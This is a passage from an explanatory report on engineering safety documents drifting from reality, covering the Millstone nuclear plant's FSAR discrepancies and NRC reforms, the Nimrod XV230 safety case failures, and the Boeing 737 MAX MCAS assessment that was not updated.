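| NRC's hours inspecting the process | about 12,000 | about 9,500 |
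| Faults that would impair a safety system | 0 | 0 |
| Lesser departures from the design or licensing basis | 22 | 75 |
| Minor errors | 580 | 521 |
| Restart | June 1998 | 1999 |

Northeast Utilities' *Millstone Unit 3 Discrepancy Report* (1998) describes a typical minor error, in which the FSAR's analysis of one accident incorrectly referred to a time calculated for another. The company agreed to correct the reference, which required no change to equipment or procedures.

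Unit 2's higher count of lesser departures is partly due to its age. Its original documents were vaguer, so the contractor had more room to interpret them and usually chose the stricter reading. About 20 of the 75 were in areas that the company already knew had problems and was still working through.

The contractors' samples suggest that other mismatches remained. If the unexamined systems had mismatches at the same rate, there would be about 100 more at Unit 3 and 350 more at Unit 2. Those figures are probably too high, because the contractors' other checks extended beyond the 15 and 11 systems. Callan accepted that similar findings probably existed elsewhere in Unit 3, but argued that they too would have low significance.

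Unit 3 started up on 30 June 1998, after 27 months shut down. By December it was running acceptably, but Travers (1998), in *Status Report on the Continuing Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station*, still listed control of the plant's configuration among its problems. Unit 1 never restarted, because the company decided in July 1998 that restarting it was not worth the money.

The contractors worked a total of 383,500 hours, about 190 years of work for one engineer. Borg and colleagues' interviewees most often put an average impact analysis at four to six hours, so the same time would be enough for between 64,000 and 96,000 of them. The comparison is loose, because the interviewees were describing software at one company rather than a reactor, but it supports the IAEA's view that preventing such errors takes less effort than correcting them. The total leaves out all the physical repairs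 and the company's own reviews of 151 systems, which probably took longer than checking a sample of them.

Replacing the lost electricity probably cost more than the engineering. A reactor of Unit 3's size, about 1,150 megawatts, produces roughly 8 million megawatt-hours a year. Assuming replacement power cost $30 a megawatt-hour, shutting down the unit for a year cost about $240 million, and 27 months cost more than half a billion. At that rate, the $2.1 million penalty equalled about three days of replacement power. A company deciding whether to maintain its FSAR therefore stood to lose much more from a long shutdown than from a fine.

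### The other US plants

The NRC wanted to know how many other plants had the same problem. Between 25 January and 26 April 1996, its inspectors compared parts of each plant's FSAR with the plant itself during routine inspections. *Final Safety Analysis Report Inspection Results and Planned Improvements* (Taylor, 1996) reports 219 discrepancies in 130 inspection reports covering 70 sites. More than 85% of plants had at least one discrepancy, though about a third of the inspections found none.

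The discrepancies split almost equally between design, operations and administrative matters such as editing errors. Taylor, then NRC's executive director for operations, judged about 85% of them minor. About 20 might require a change to the plant. Eight had led, or were about to lead, to NRC's more serious enforcement measures. Seven of those eight were design problems, and a poor 50.59 evaluation was a significant cause of each.

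This is the closest thing to a fleet-wide survey in the American record, but it is a poor measure of how many discrepancies existed. The inspectors found 219, or about three per site, whereas one plant that reviewed its own FSAR extensively found several hundred, all minor. If other plants resembled it, the inspectors had found about 1% of the total. The FSAR was also the wrong place to look for the worst problems. Taylor noted that an FSAR holds only a small part of a plant's design basis, and that NRC had found much more significant faults in engineering calculations and modifications at some sites, including Millstone.

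A separate review covered refuelling at every operating reactor. NRC concluded that pool cooling was adequate everywhere, although safety margins and the clarity of the requirements varied. A few plants may have refuelled in ways that their FSARs did not describe.

In October 1996 NRC required every power reactor licensee to explain under oath how it controlled its design and configuration, how it found and corrected problems, and why it believed that its plant and procedures matched the design basis. Such answers show whether a licensee has procedures, but they are much weaker evidence that the plant matches its documents, since Millstone's managers had given NRC written assurances for years. NRC therefore planned to use the replies to decide where to send design inspectors.

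The inspection teams combined NRC engineers with design specialists from outside engineering firms. NRC budgeted $4.5 million a year for 12 inspections, or $375,000 each, which is small compared with the cost of Millstone's recovery. By February 1997, teams had visited three plants: St. Lucie in Florida, Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and Washington Nuclear Project-2.

Inspections in this period found similar problems. At one plant, a team reported to NRC that the licensee had frequently failed to incorporate plant changes when it compared systems with the FSAR and design documents. The team also questioned a calculation for a heat exchanger that removes heat from the reactor. When the licensee redid the calculation, the heat exchanger still passed, but with a smaller margin. At St. Lucie, an NRC inspector found FSAR errors in 1997 and concluded that the licensee's own review would have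 missed them. Licensees that answered NRC's letter by promising to review their FSARs might therefore have missed some errors.

One of the more serious findings was at Haddam Neck, another Connecticut plant run by Northeast Utilities, where staff had removed a block in the floor that protected equipment from flooding. NRC held that this raised an unreviewed safety question, so the company should have asked for NRC's approval first.

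### Did the discrepancies justify the cost?

A critic could reasonably say that NRC and the industry spent heavily to correct paperwork. Most of the fleet's discrepancies were minor. The contractors at Millstone worked 383,500 hours and found no fault that would have impaired a safety system. NRC accepted that Unit 1's early fuel moves had no actual safety consequences, and that none of the violations behind the $2.1 million penalty had harmed the public.

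NRC staff shared some of this doubt. New requirements for existing plants must normally increase protection substantially. Thompson warned that most of the long-term measures under discussion, such as making every licensee compile its licensing basis, would probably fail that test. He also worried that checking documents would take inspectors away from watching how plants ran.

But the contractors' count of zero is a misleading measure of the risk before the shutdown, because they examined the systems after the company had spent many months finding and correcting its own mistakes. The count shows that the company's review worked. To estimate the review's benefit, one has to look at what inspectors found before it, when some safety equipment at Millstone had been degraded or unable to work for extended periods.

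The minor discrepancies were also hard to separate from the others without looking at all of them. NRC's risk specialists read short descriptions of the 219 and picked out seven that might matter. Most of the seven involved a possible common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent safety systems, or hazards such as steam or flooding spreading from one piece of equipment to another. At one plant, ventilation dampers were installed backwards and stayed that way for about four years, which counted as one discrepancy, just as a wrong cross-reference would.

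Inaccurate documents don't account for the full cost of the shutdown either. Nearly half the penalty was for ignoring known problems, and the NRC also required the company to change how it treated employees who raised concerns. A plant with an inaccurate FSAR but managers who fixed problems promptly would probably have had a much shorter shutdown.

The critic is right about the fleet's editorial errors, which licensees could correct at their next routine update. The case for a thorough review at Millstone seems strong, because the managers' assurances had proved unreliable and nobody could say which of the three units' systems still matched their designs. It is harder to judge whether the review needed to take more than two years. NRC never estimated how much the mismatches had raised the chance of an accident, so there is no figure to compare with the cost.

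### A less strict test for changes

Millstone made an existing problem with the old wording of 50.59 more urgent. A change raised an unreviewed safety question if it "may" increase the probability of an accident, which, read literally, covers any increase, however small. Licensees and NRC staff had long disagreed about how to apply this test. In 1997 the staff proposed that the commissioners reconsider both the threshold and which parts of a plant the rule should cover.

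The NRC revised the rule in 1999, with effect from 2001, replacing the term "unreviewed safety question" with eight criteria. Four require a licensee to get approval if a change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of an equipment malfunction, or the consequences of either. Two more require approval if the change could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a different result. The 'different result' criterion has caused difficulty for digital control systems. The last two require approval if the change would exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material, or if the licensee departs from an analysis method described in the FSAR.

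The revision reduced the number of trivial changes that needed a licence amendment. It did not make the FSAR more accurate, and a licensee still needs an accurate FSAR to judge whether an increase is minimal.

In July 2026, NRC proposed loosening the test further. Licensees could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is no more than minimal. They could also change some analysis methods that NRC previously had to review, provided they had an acceptable programme for checking the new methods (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The proposal was apparently not yet final on 28 October 2026, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor regulation completed under the same presidential order.

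### A second dispute over waiting times

In 2010 Millstone had a new owner, Dominion. Unit 2's FSAR required operators to wait 150 hours after shutdown before moving used fuel. Dominion changed the figure to 100 hours without asking the NRC, treating this as a change it could make on its own authority.

NRC investigated and in April 2015 described this as an apparent violation. It made a similar allegation about an earlier change to the FSAR, in which Dominion had stopped relying on certain pumps in its analysis of an accident where pressure-relief valves open by mistake. It also alleged that Dominion had given NRC incomplete and inaccurate information about the pumps. The two sides settled through mediation but never agreed on whether any violation had been wilful.

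Under the settlement, which NRC made binding in August 2015, Dominion restored the earlier requirements and applied for licence amendments. NRC's *Confirmation of Completion of Actions Taken by Dominion Nuclear Connecticut, Inc* (2017) records that NRC approved both changes in late 2016. Operators may now begin moving fuel after 100 hours, at an average of no more than six assemblies an hour. Dominion's figure was therefore acceptable, at least with that limit on the rate, but it had been in the FSAR for years before NRC reviewed the analysis behind it.

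Dominion also had to find out whether it had made other mistakes of this kind. Independent reviewers took a random sample of its 50.59 paperwork from 2002 to 2015. The sample contained 16 full evaluations, 203 shorter screenings and 320 decisions about whether the rule applied. NRC inspectors rechecked four of the full evaluations and found nothing significant. A random sample like this could provide an estimate of how often a licensee misjudges its changes, and it is much cheaper than rebuilding a design basis.

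A separate review by Dominion found that managers had paid only intermittent attention to the 50.59 process. Their attention had improved after NRC inspectors first raised problems, then slipped again. On the 100 hours, Dominion concluded that its staff had gone ahead without challenging the plan rigorously enough, "even when prompted by the licensing and 50.59 screening process".

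## Nimrod XV230: aircraft modifications that the safety case missed

None of the violations behind Millstone's penalty harmed the public. The RAF's Nimrod aircraft also differed from their documents, and on 2 September 2006 one of them, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) and its contractors had finished a safety case for the Nimrod 18 months earlier. They had listed the hazard that probably destroyed XV230, but the MOD had graded it as tolerable.

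In December 2007 the government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister known for aviation cases, to investigate the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is now a standard reference in British guidance on writing safety cases.

### Three changes that brought fuel and heat together

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. XV230 was the first to enter RAF service, in October 1969. In the Review's executive summary, Haddon-Cave blames three design flaws, which the manufacturers introduced about ten years apart.

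The first modification was the cross-feed duct, which Hawker Siddeley fitted in about 1969. According to an account of the accident by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, the duct carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down in flight and restart them. It ran close to fuel pipes through the bottom of the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment next to a fuel tank. Leaked fuel could collect there.

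Around 1979 British Aerospace added the supplementary conditioning pack, an extra air-conditioning system that took its hot air from the cross-feed duct. Crews had previously used this duct mainly to start engines, but it now stayed hot throughout the flight.

The third flaw came with equipment for refuelling in the air. The RAF first used such equipment on Nimrods in 1982, and British Aerospace installed a permanent version in about 1989. While a tanker was filling the aircraft, fuel could overflow through a valve just ahead of the dry bay, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through joints and seals. Fuel could therefore reach the duct even if no pipe or coupling leaked, which had not been possible before the equipment was fitted.

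*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes XV230's last minutes. About 90 seconds after the aircraft finished taking fuel from a tanker, the crew received a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from another bay. The aircraft lost cabin pressure within a minute, and within two minutes a camera operator reported flames behind the starboard engines. The pilots sent a Mayday and turned towards Kandahar. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. The crew could not put the fire out because they could not reach the burning part of the fuselage and it had no automatic extinguisher.

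Enemy forces cut short the investigators' work at the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so investigators could only judge which causes were most likely. The RAF's Board of Inquiry thought an overflow during refuelling and a leaking fuel coupling were equally likely. Haddon-Cave had new evidence and thought the overflow more likely. In that scenario the valve and the duct both worked as designed, and the Military Aviation Authority considers it "at least as likely as not" that nothing on the aircraft failed. If so, better maintenance would not have saved XV230, and preventing the accident required someone to work out what the three features could do together.

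### Writing the safety case

The MOD made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had started in April 2001. It continued until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

According to the Review's executive summary, BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case. BAE Systems was the successor to the companies that had introduced all three flaws. The MOD's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed the fleet's support, carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

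BAE Systems had to identify the hazards, assess the risk from each and record how it was controlled. It left 40% of the hazards "Open", with work unfinished, and 30% "Unclassified". For many of these, it only vaguely recommended more work. The engineers had identified the relevant hazard, H73, which was the risk of a catastrophic fire from the cross-feed duct and conditioning pack, but they failed to assess it and left it both Open and Unclassified.

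At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task. Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained. The project team could have found the number by reading the reports carefully, but did not. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the work. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave (2017), *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, describes the sign-off as taking place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

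The project team then graded the remaining risks itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". George Baber, who had led the team, told the inquest that it had rated an explosion in the dry bay "improbable". According to Army Technology, he testified that the rating should have been higher, which would have prompted further action, and that having fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw".

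Haddon-Cave's explanation is that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe an aircraft is safe will be less alarmed than they should be when 40% of its hazards are left open.

Haddon-Cave overstated the point in the 2017 speech when he called the safety case "entirely outsourced". His own report attributes the third phase to the MOD, whose staff graded H73 as tolerable. Outsourcing still did harm, because the project team paid others to think about the hazards and lost the ability to judge their answers.

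### What was false from the start

The Military Aviation Authority has compared the safety case with the aircraft. The table lists the safety case's main errors about the dry bay and the likely origin of each.

| Safety case | Aircraft | Origin of the error |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither | Never true |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only while engines started | It was in use throughout the flight, to supply the conditioning pack | Roughly true until about 1979 |
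| Insulation kept the outside of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others | Partly design, partly age |
| A leak from a fuel coupling would occur once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 | Contradicted by service records |
| No assessment of overflowing fuel reaching the bay | Fuel had overflowed during earlier refuellings, and could re-enter the fuselage | Missed since air-to-air refuelling began |

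The figure for leaks is the easiest to check. If it covers leaks from any coupling on an aircraft, the fleet would have needed to fly 30 million hours a year to produce 30 leaks, the equivalent of about 3,400 aircraft flying continuously. If it applies to each coupling separately, the error is much smaller, because a Nimrod had many couplings. The Military Aviation Authority calls the figure far too optimistic in any case, as anyone who maintained the aircraft would have known.

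Every error in the table was already in the safety case when the project team accepted it, so strictly the safety case was wrong from the start rather than outdated by later changes. But two of the errors arose because the writers overlooked old modifications. Their description of the duct matched the aircraft only as it was until about 1979.

The Nimrod is therefore more useful as evidence of what happens when a fleet is modified for 30 years without an explicit safety argument and someone then has to write one. It is weak evidence about how fast safety cases go out of date after acceptance. The safety case work from 2001 to 2005 was in effect the thorough re-examination that a periodic review is meant to provide, but it missed hazards it should have caught.

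In November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, the duct supplying the conditioning pack burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". But nobody was analysing past duct failures or watching for a trend in fuel leaks, so the burst did not prompt anyone to re-examine H73.

The MOD's Tornado team treated its old aircraft differently. Tornado IPTL's *Tornado MAR Safety Case* (2004) starts from an "implicit" safety case, which the team deemed to exist on 29 April 2003. Every later change that affected the aircraft's release to service needed an explicit safety case. This approach takes less work than reconstructing decades of design decisions, and it concentrates effort on new modifications. But it depends on the aircraft having been safe on the baseline date. If the Nimrod team had done the same, the duct, the conditioning pack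 and the refuelling equipment would all have predated the baseline, and the team might never have listed H73.

Haddon-Cave reports that Kelly and McDermid advised against both extremes. They thought it counter-productive to reconstruct the safety case that someone should have written when the system was new. For an old aircraft, they would start from the hazards, identify what controls each one today, and spend money where the controls look inadequate. That approach would have led directly to hazard H73.

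### Twelve faults and a proposed remedy

Haddon-Cave did not think the Nimrod was unusual. He listed twelve faults in military safety cases generally:

- They were too long and repetitive, sometimes to justify the consultant's invoice.
- They used obscure language.
- They treated trivial hazards and catastrophic ones alike.
- For old equipment, they amounted to "archaeology" among decades-old design papers.
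- Project teams routinely outsourced them to consultants, some of whom had never seen the equipment.
- They lacked input from operators and maintainers.
- They cost too much for the risks they covered.
- They ignored the effects of age.
- Their writers wanted to show compliance, and tended to give the answer the customer wanted.
- Auditors checked the process and not the substance.
- They set out to show that the equipment was safe, when they should have asked what could make it unsafe.
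- They were not "living documents", and sat on a shelf once complete.

The last of these bears most directly on keeping a safety case current. The Nimrod safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, near Manchester. The operators at RAF Kinloss in Scotland, where the Nimrods were based, did not know the safety case existed, so they could not have noticed when the aircraft no longer matched it.

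Operators and maintainers also know things that design papers do not record. The crews knew that the duct ran hot throughout the flight, and the mechanics knew how often couplings leaked. Sir Clive Loader, who commanded the RAF's air operations, wrote after the accident that any review of the safety case must involve air and ground crews, because they know most about how the aircraft fly and have the greatest personal interest in their safety.

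Safety case writers who describe an aircraft "as designed" and ignore its age will count on insulation that has since crumbled. In 1998 the MOD planned to retire the Nimrod MR2 in 2006, but delays to its replacement kept it flying past that date, with a safety case that described it as new.

The list is one investigator's judgement, and it does not include how many safety cases had each fault. *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, a summary by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, reports that Haddon-Cave said "a significant proportion" of the MOD's safety cases had such problems. That is still more than the surveys of practitioners could establish, since he had spent nearly two years inside the MOD, which commissioned the safety cases.

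He recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", because the old name encouraged people to assume from the start that the aircraft was safe. Each type of aircraft would have a single concise Risk Case for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks. The armed forces and their regulator would write and maintain the Risk Case themselves, with a major role for front-line crews and mechanics, and the regulator would own it.

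A shorter safety case should be easier to update, because engineers have less to check after each modification. But a writer who shortens one may cut an assumption that the next modification makes false.

### When did the decline begin?

Haddon-Cave dates the decline in the MOD's airworthiness practice from 1998. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, the Review's chapter on that period, starts with the Strategic Defence Review, which set off years of cuts and reorganisation. The MOD told its logistics organisation to reduce output costs by 20% over five years. The post of Chief Engineer RAF disappeared, as did full airworthiness audits and the Inspectorate of Flight Safety. Baber's team had to find savings while supporting operations in Afghanistan and Iraq. Baber told Haddon-Cave that he felt "abandoned" after the MOD removed a senior tier of airworthiness oversight above him.

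*The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a website that disputes Haddon-Cave's account, dates the start of the decline about a decade earlier and attributes it to a 1987 policy circulated in January 1988. If that is right, the later cuts made an existing problem worse, and Haddon-Cave's criticism of the two officers who ran defence logistics from 1999 to 2004 does not cover whoever was responsible before them.

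Some of Haddon-Cave's own evidence supports the critics. In July 1998, the month in which the government published the Strategic Defence Review, an RAF inspection team reported low staffing, declining experience and overstretch in the Nimrod force. The team said that flight safety surveys over the previous two years had found the same problems. The cuts came later, so they cannot have caused them. Officials dismissed the team's report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". According to FlightGlobal, the Board of Inquiry also concluded that the MOD had failed for around two decades to recognise fully the risk from Nimrod fuel leaks.

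But the same inspection also supports Haddon-Cave. In 1998 the RAF still had an inspectorate that could examine a whole fleet and report unwelcome findings, but within a few years it no longer did. Whatever had happened in the 1980s, the people who wrote and accepted the safety case also worked under the later pressures. Most plausibly, poor practice began before 1998 and the cuts removed the people most likely to notice it. If so, restoring the organisation of 1997 would not have been enough, because it had also overlooked the refuelling hazard.

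### New rules for military aircraft

The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) began work on 1 April 2010 as an independent regulator within the MOD, according to the MAA External Audit Panel, which checked progress against each of Haddon-Cave's recommendations. The MAA's *RA1205 Issue 8* now requires a safety case for every aircraft on, or destined for, the military register. The case must cover both the aircraft's design and how people operate it.

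The Authority did not follow Haddon-Cave on every point. It kept the name "safety case", and it gave ownership of each in-service case to the operating duty holder, the senior commander responsible for operating the aircraft, whereas Haddon-Cave had wanted the regulator to own it. The Authority's choice of owner looks better, because a regulator that owned the safety case would have to judge its own argument.

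When the Military Aviation Authority announced a revision of the rules eight years after it opened, it said its audits still showed that people developing and using safety cases had a poor grasp of what these required, "especially during acquisition of new capabilities". According to its manual, safety cases were all too often a store of evidence with no argument connecting it to a claim. These findings don't show how many safety cases were out of date, but they suggest that many would have been hard to update, because without a written argument an engineer cannot trace which claims a modification affects.

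The Military Aviation Authority commissioned a study from Niteworks, a partnership between the MOD, industry and universities. It then revised the rule and issued its first safety case manual, according to its *NAA 19/13*. The manual requires a safety case to match the aircraft as designed, maintained and operated. The Nimrod's safety case would have failed these comparisons.

A further revision in 2022 required independent assurance of a safety case before an aircraft enters service. Once the aircraft is in service, the operating duty holder must obtain assurance of the "Live" safety case every year, at a meeting of the aircraft's safety working group. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RI 2022/05* (2022) gave organisations until 31 March 2023 to adapt.

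An annual check should catch a missed modification much sooner than a ten-yearly review. But the safety case's owner is also the person who has to obtain the assurance, and the compulsory independent check comes at the start of the aircraft's life. XV230 had been in service for 35 years when the MOD accepted its safety case. For an old aircraft, a lot therefore depends on how thoroughly the Authority's own auditors check.

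### What people at one RAF base noticed

The rules are easier to trace than people's habits. A researcher who had spent 24 years as an engineer interviewed 30 people at RAF Waddington in Lincolnshire in early 2011 and conducted 21 more interviews there in 2016. The researcher had worked on the base during the changes. The interviewees were volunteers, mostly sergeants and above, and they talked more about safety in general than about safety cases.

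Most thought the RAF was safer than before the Review, but few thought it was as safe as it should be. The clearest improvement was in reporting. RAF staff filed ten reports of errors under the old system in 2008, and more than 1,000 under its replacement in the year after Haddon-Cave's findings. Such reports can show where a safety case no longer matches daily practice, as the records of leaking couplings could have done. But few people at Waddington had the time or training to analyse the reports, which were stored in several incompatible databases.

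Some interviewees thought that paper safety had returned in another form. One said that staff had so much assurance work that they spent more time "pushing paperwork than digging into the nitty gritty". The base recorded measures meant to reduce each risk to an acceptable level, but did not routinely test whether they worked. The Nimrod safety case contained this sort of error when it recorded a fire suppression system that did not exist, which a single visit to the aircraft would have revealed.

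People also still took short cuts under pressure, partly because they thought they had too few staff to follow the written procedures. A safety case that relies on those procedures is then out of date. Commanders were legally accountable for the risks but had little control over who filled the key safety posts, which often went to people the RAF could not deploy for medical or personal reasons.

Ageing also remained a problem. Later in 2016, Aerossurance notes, the RAF effectively grounded all six of its Sentry radar aircraft after a routine inspection found serious faults in their wiring and cabin conditioning systems, before any fire broke out.

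## Boeing 737 MAX: a safety assessment that did not follow a design change

In 2016, while the Boeing 737 MAX was still in flight testing, Boeing made an automatic flight-control function much more powerful but did not update the written safety assessment. The modifications overlooked in the Nimrod's safety case, by contrast, were decades old. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

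Boeing changed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) before certification, so its safety assessment was already out of date when the FAA approved the aircraft. The MAX was the fourth generation of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and much of its paperwork consisted of revisions to documents for the previous model, the 737 NG.

### How a system safety assessment works

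In civil aviation, a system safety assessment does for one aircraft system roughly what a safety case does for a whole plant. The manufacturer's engineers list the failure conditions, meaning the ways in which a function can go wrong, such as the tail moving when nobody has commanded it. They then put each failure condition in a severity class, which determines how rare it has to be. The usual limits are:

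| Severity class | Typical effect | No more than once in |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Reduced control or redundancy, or noticeably more work | 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, possibly a few deaths | 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 billion flight hours |

Engineers show that the design meets the limit by working backwards from the failure condition to its possible causes and forwards from each component's faults to their effects. No single fault may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is. The higher classes also require more thorough analysis, so if an engineer chooses too low a class, the mistake is less likely to be found.

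The class often depends on what the pilots do. Boeing used four assumptions for flight controls on all its models, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple* (2019). It assumed that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and could counter it with the normal controls, that doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength, that they would act immediately to relieve any heavy force on the controls, and that they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

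FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. For test flights, it often gives a pilot one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. The FAA later invited experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine the MAX's certification alongside its own staff. This panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found no studies to support the times in the guidance, according to its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). A NASA study of airline pilots had measured substantially longer times, even for events that the pilots expected.

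### From 0.6 degrees to 2.5

The MAX has larger engines than the 737 NG, and they tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was high. MCAS countered this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and a sensor showed a high angle of attack. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

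Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. This version could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing decided to use MCAS at low speed as well, because the aircraft handled unacceptably as it approached a stall. Slower air exerts less force on the tail, so the stabiliser had to move further. The Indonesian accident investigators, whose conclusions AirInsight quotes, put the new limit at 2.5 degrees.

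MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so it would reach the old limit in just over two seconds and the new one in just over nine. The flight recorder data match the new limit, with the first automatic movement lasting ten seconds on the Lion Air flight and nine on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

This made the pilots' response time matter more. Under the old limit, MCAS would finish moving the stabiliser before the four seconds were up. Under the new one, the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees if a pilot took four seconds to respond, and the full 2.5 if the pilot took ten. MCAS could also push the nose down again five seconds after the pilots corrected the trim with the switches on their control wheels, if the sensor still gave a high reading.

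Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case and concluded that extending the function to low speeds did not require a new safety assessment. This reasoning has some basis in physics. The force on the tail grows roughly with the square of the airspeed, so moving the stabiliser 2.5 degrees at one speed produces about the same force as moving it 0.6 degrees at twice that speed. But this comparison covers only single movements at steady speeds, not an aircraft that accelerates after the stabiliser has moved or a function that keeps repeating because its sensor is broken.

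### Which documents Boeing revised

The panel could trace the change through the revisions of the MCAS software requirements, but the other documents were not updated to match. Revision C contained only the high-speed settings. Boeing added the low-speed settings in Revision D, during flight tests, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

| Document | After the 2016 change |
|---|---|
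| Software requirements | Boeing issued Revisions D and E |
| Preliminary hazard assessment | Boeing repeated it in a simulator and kept the same severity class |
| System safety assessment | Still covered Revision C |
| Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment | Did not mention the low-speed function |
| Draft operating manual for pilots | Boeing removed the description of MCAS |

Boeing did reconsider the hazard. The NTSB reports that pilots evaluated the more powerful MCAS in a motion simulator and that Boeing again classed an uncommanded activation in normal flight as "major". The Joint Authorities Technical Review saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C, though the panel did not have access to everything, partly because of export controls and the confidentiality of accident investigations. Both accounts can be true, because a simulator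 session can show whether a pilot copes with a moving stabiliser but is not an analysis of what might make it move.

A separate Boeing analysis looked at combinations of failures across the whole aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it examined only the worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. Boeing already rated that case as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But a single false reading is much more likely than two faults at once, and MCAS had made it far more dangerous than it was on the 737 NG.

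Boeing also set a lenient limit on how often MCAS could fail. It rated one MCAS failure condition, in a less usual part of the aircraft's range of speeds and manoeuvres, as "hazardous", which meant it could occur no more than once in 10 million hours. Because Boeing assumed the aircraft would be in that part of the range only a thousandth of the time, it allowed MCAS itself to fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. The panel said this was not standard industry practice and that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

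Kelly and McDermid had found that many safety cases left their assumptions unwritten. Boeing wrote down its assumptions about pilots, but in internal memos called coordination sheets, separate from the DOORS database that held many of its requirements. The panel could see no obvious way for an engineer who changed a requirement to find out which assumptions depended on it.

### Who at the FAA knew

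Boeing mentioned MCAS to FAA officials in 2012 and 2013 but focused on the larger engines and other differences from the 737 NG, according to a timeline compiled by the US transport department's inspector general and reported in Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020). The FAA did not review MCAS in detail because Boeing had indicated that it would seldom activate.

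Boeing did not send FAA documents describing the 2016 change. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), drawing on the same timeline, reports that FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. Shortly after the change, FAA agreed that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training. Insurance Journal reports that the official who approved this told investigators that nobody had mentioned the redesign. The FAA board that decides what training pilots need therefore assessed the aircraft without fully knowing about one of its flight-control functions.

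Even a diligent FAA engineer would have struggled to understand MCAS from Boeing's submissions, because the description was scattered across revised 737 NG documents, none of which covered the whole function. Boeing submitted only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late for the FAA to influence the design. The summary left out the assumptions about pilots, which stayed in the coordination sheets. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737*, reports that the inspector general also found key assumptions about pilot reactions missing from the assessment that the FAA received.

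The FAA had also handed over much of the checking. US law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf, a common practice worldwide. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. It covered the 737 and four other Boeing programmes, and did some certification work itself. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2021), the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash.

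### Would an updated assessment have prevented the crashes?

If Boeing had updated the safety assessment alone and kept the same assumptions, the conclusion would probably not have changed. Boeing had already repeated the hazard assessment with the more powerful MCAS and reached the same answer.

Boeing's engineers tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The weakness of these tests was that they did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which would also have set off a stick shaker (a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall) and warnings that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Unlike the pilots in the simulator, who faced one problem, the crews in the accidents faced several and had to work out that they had a common cause.

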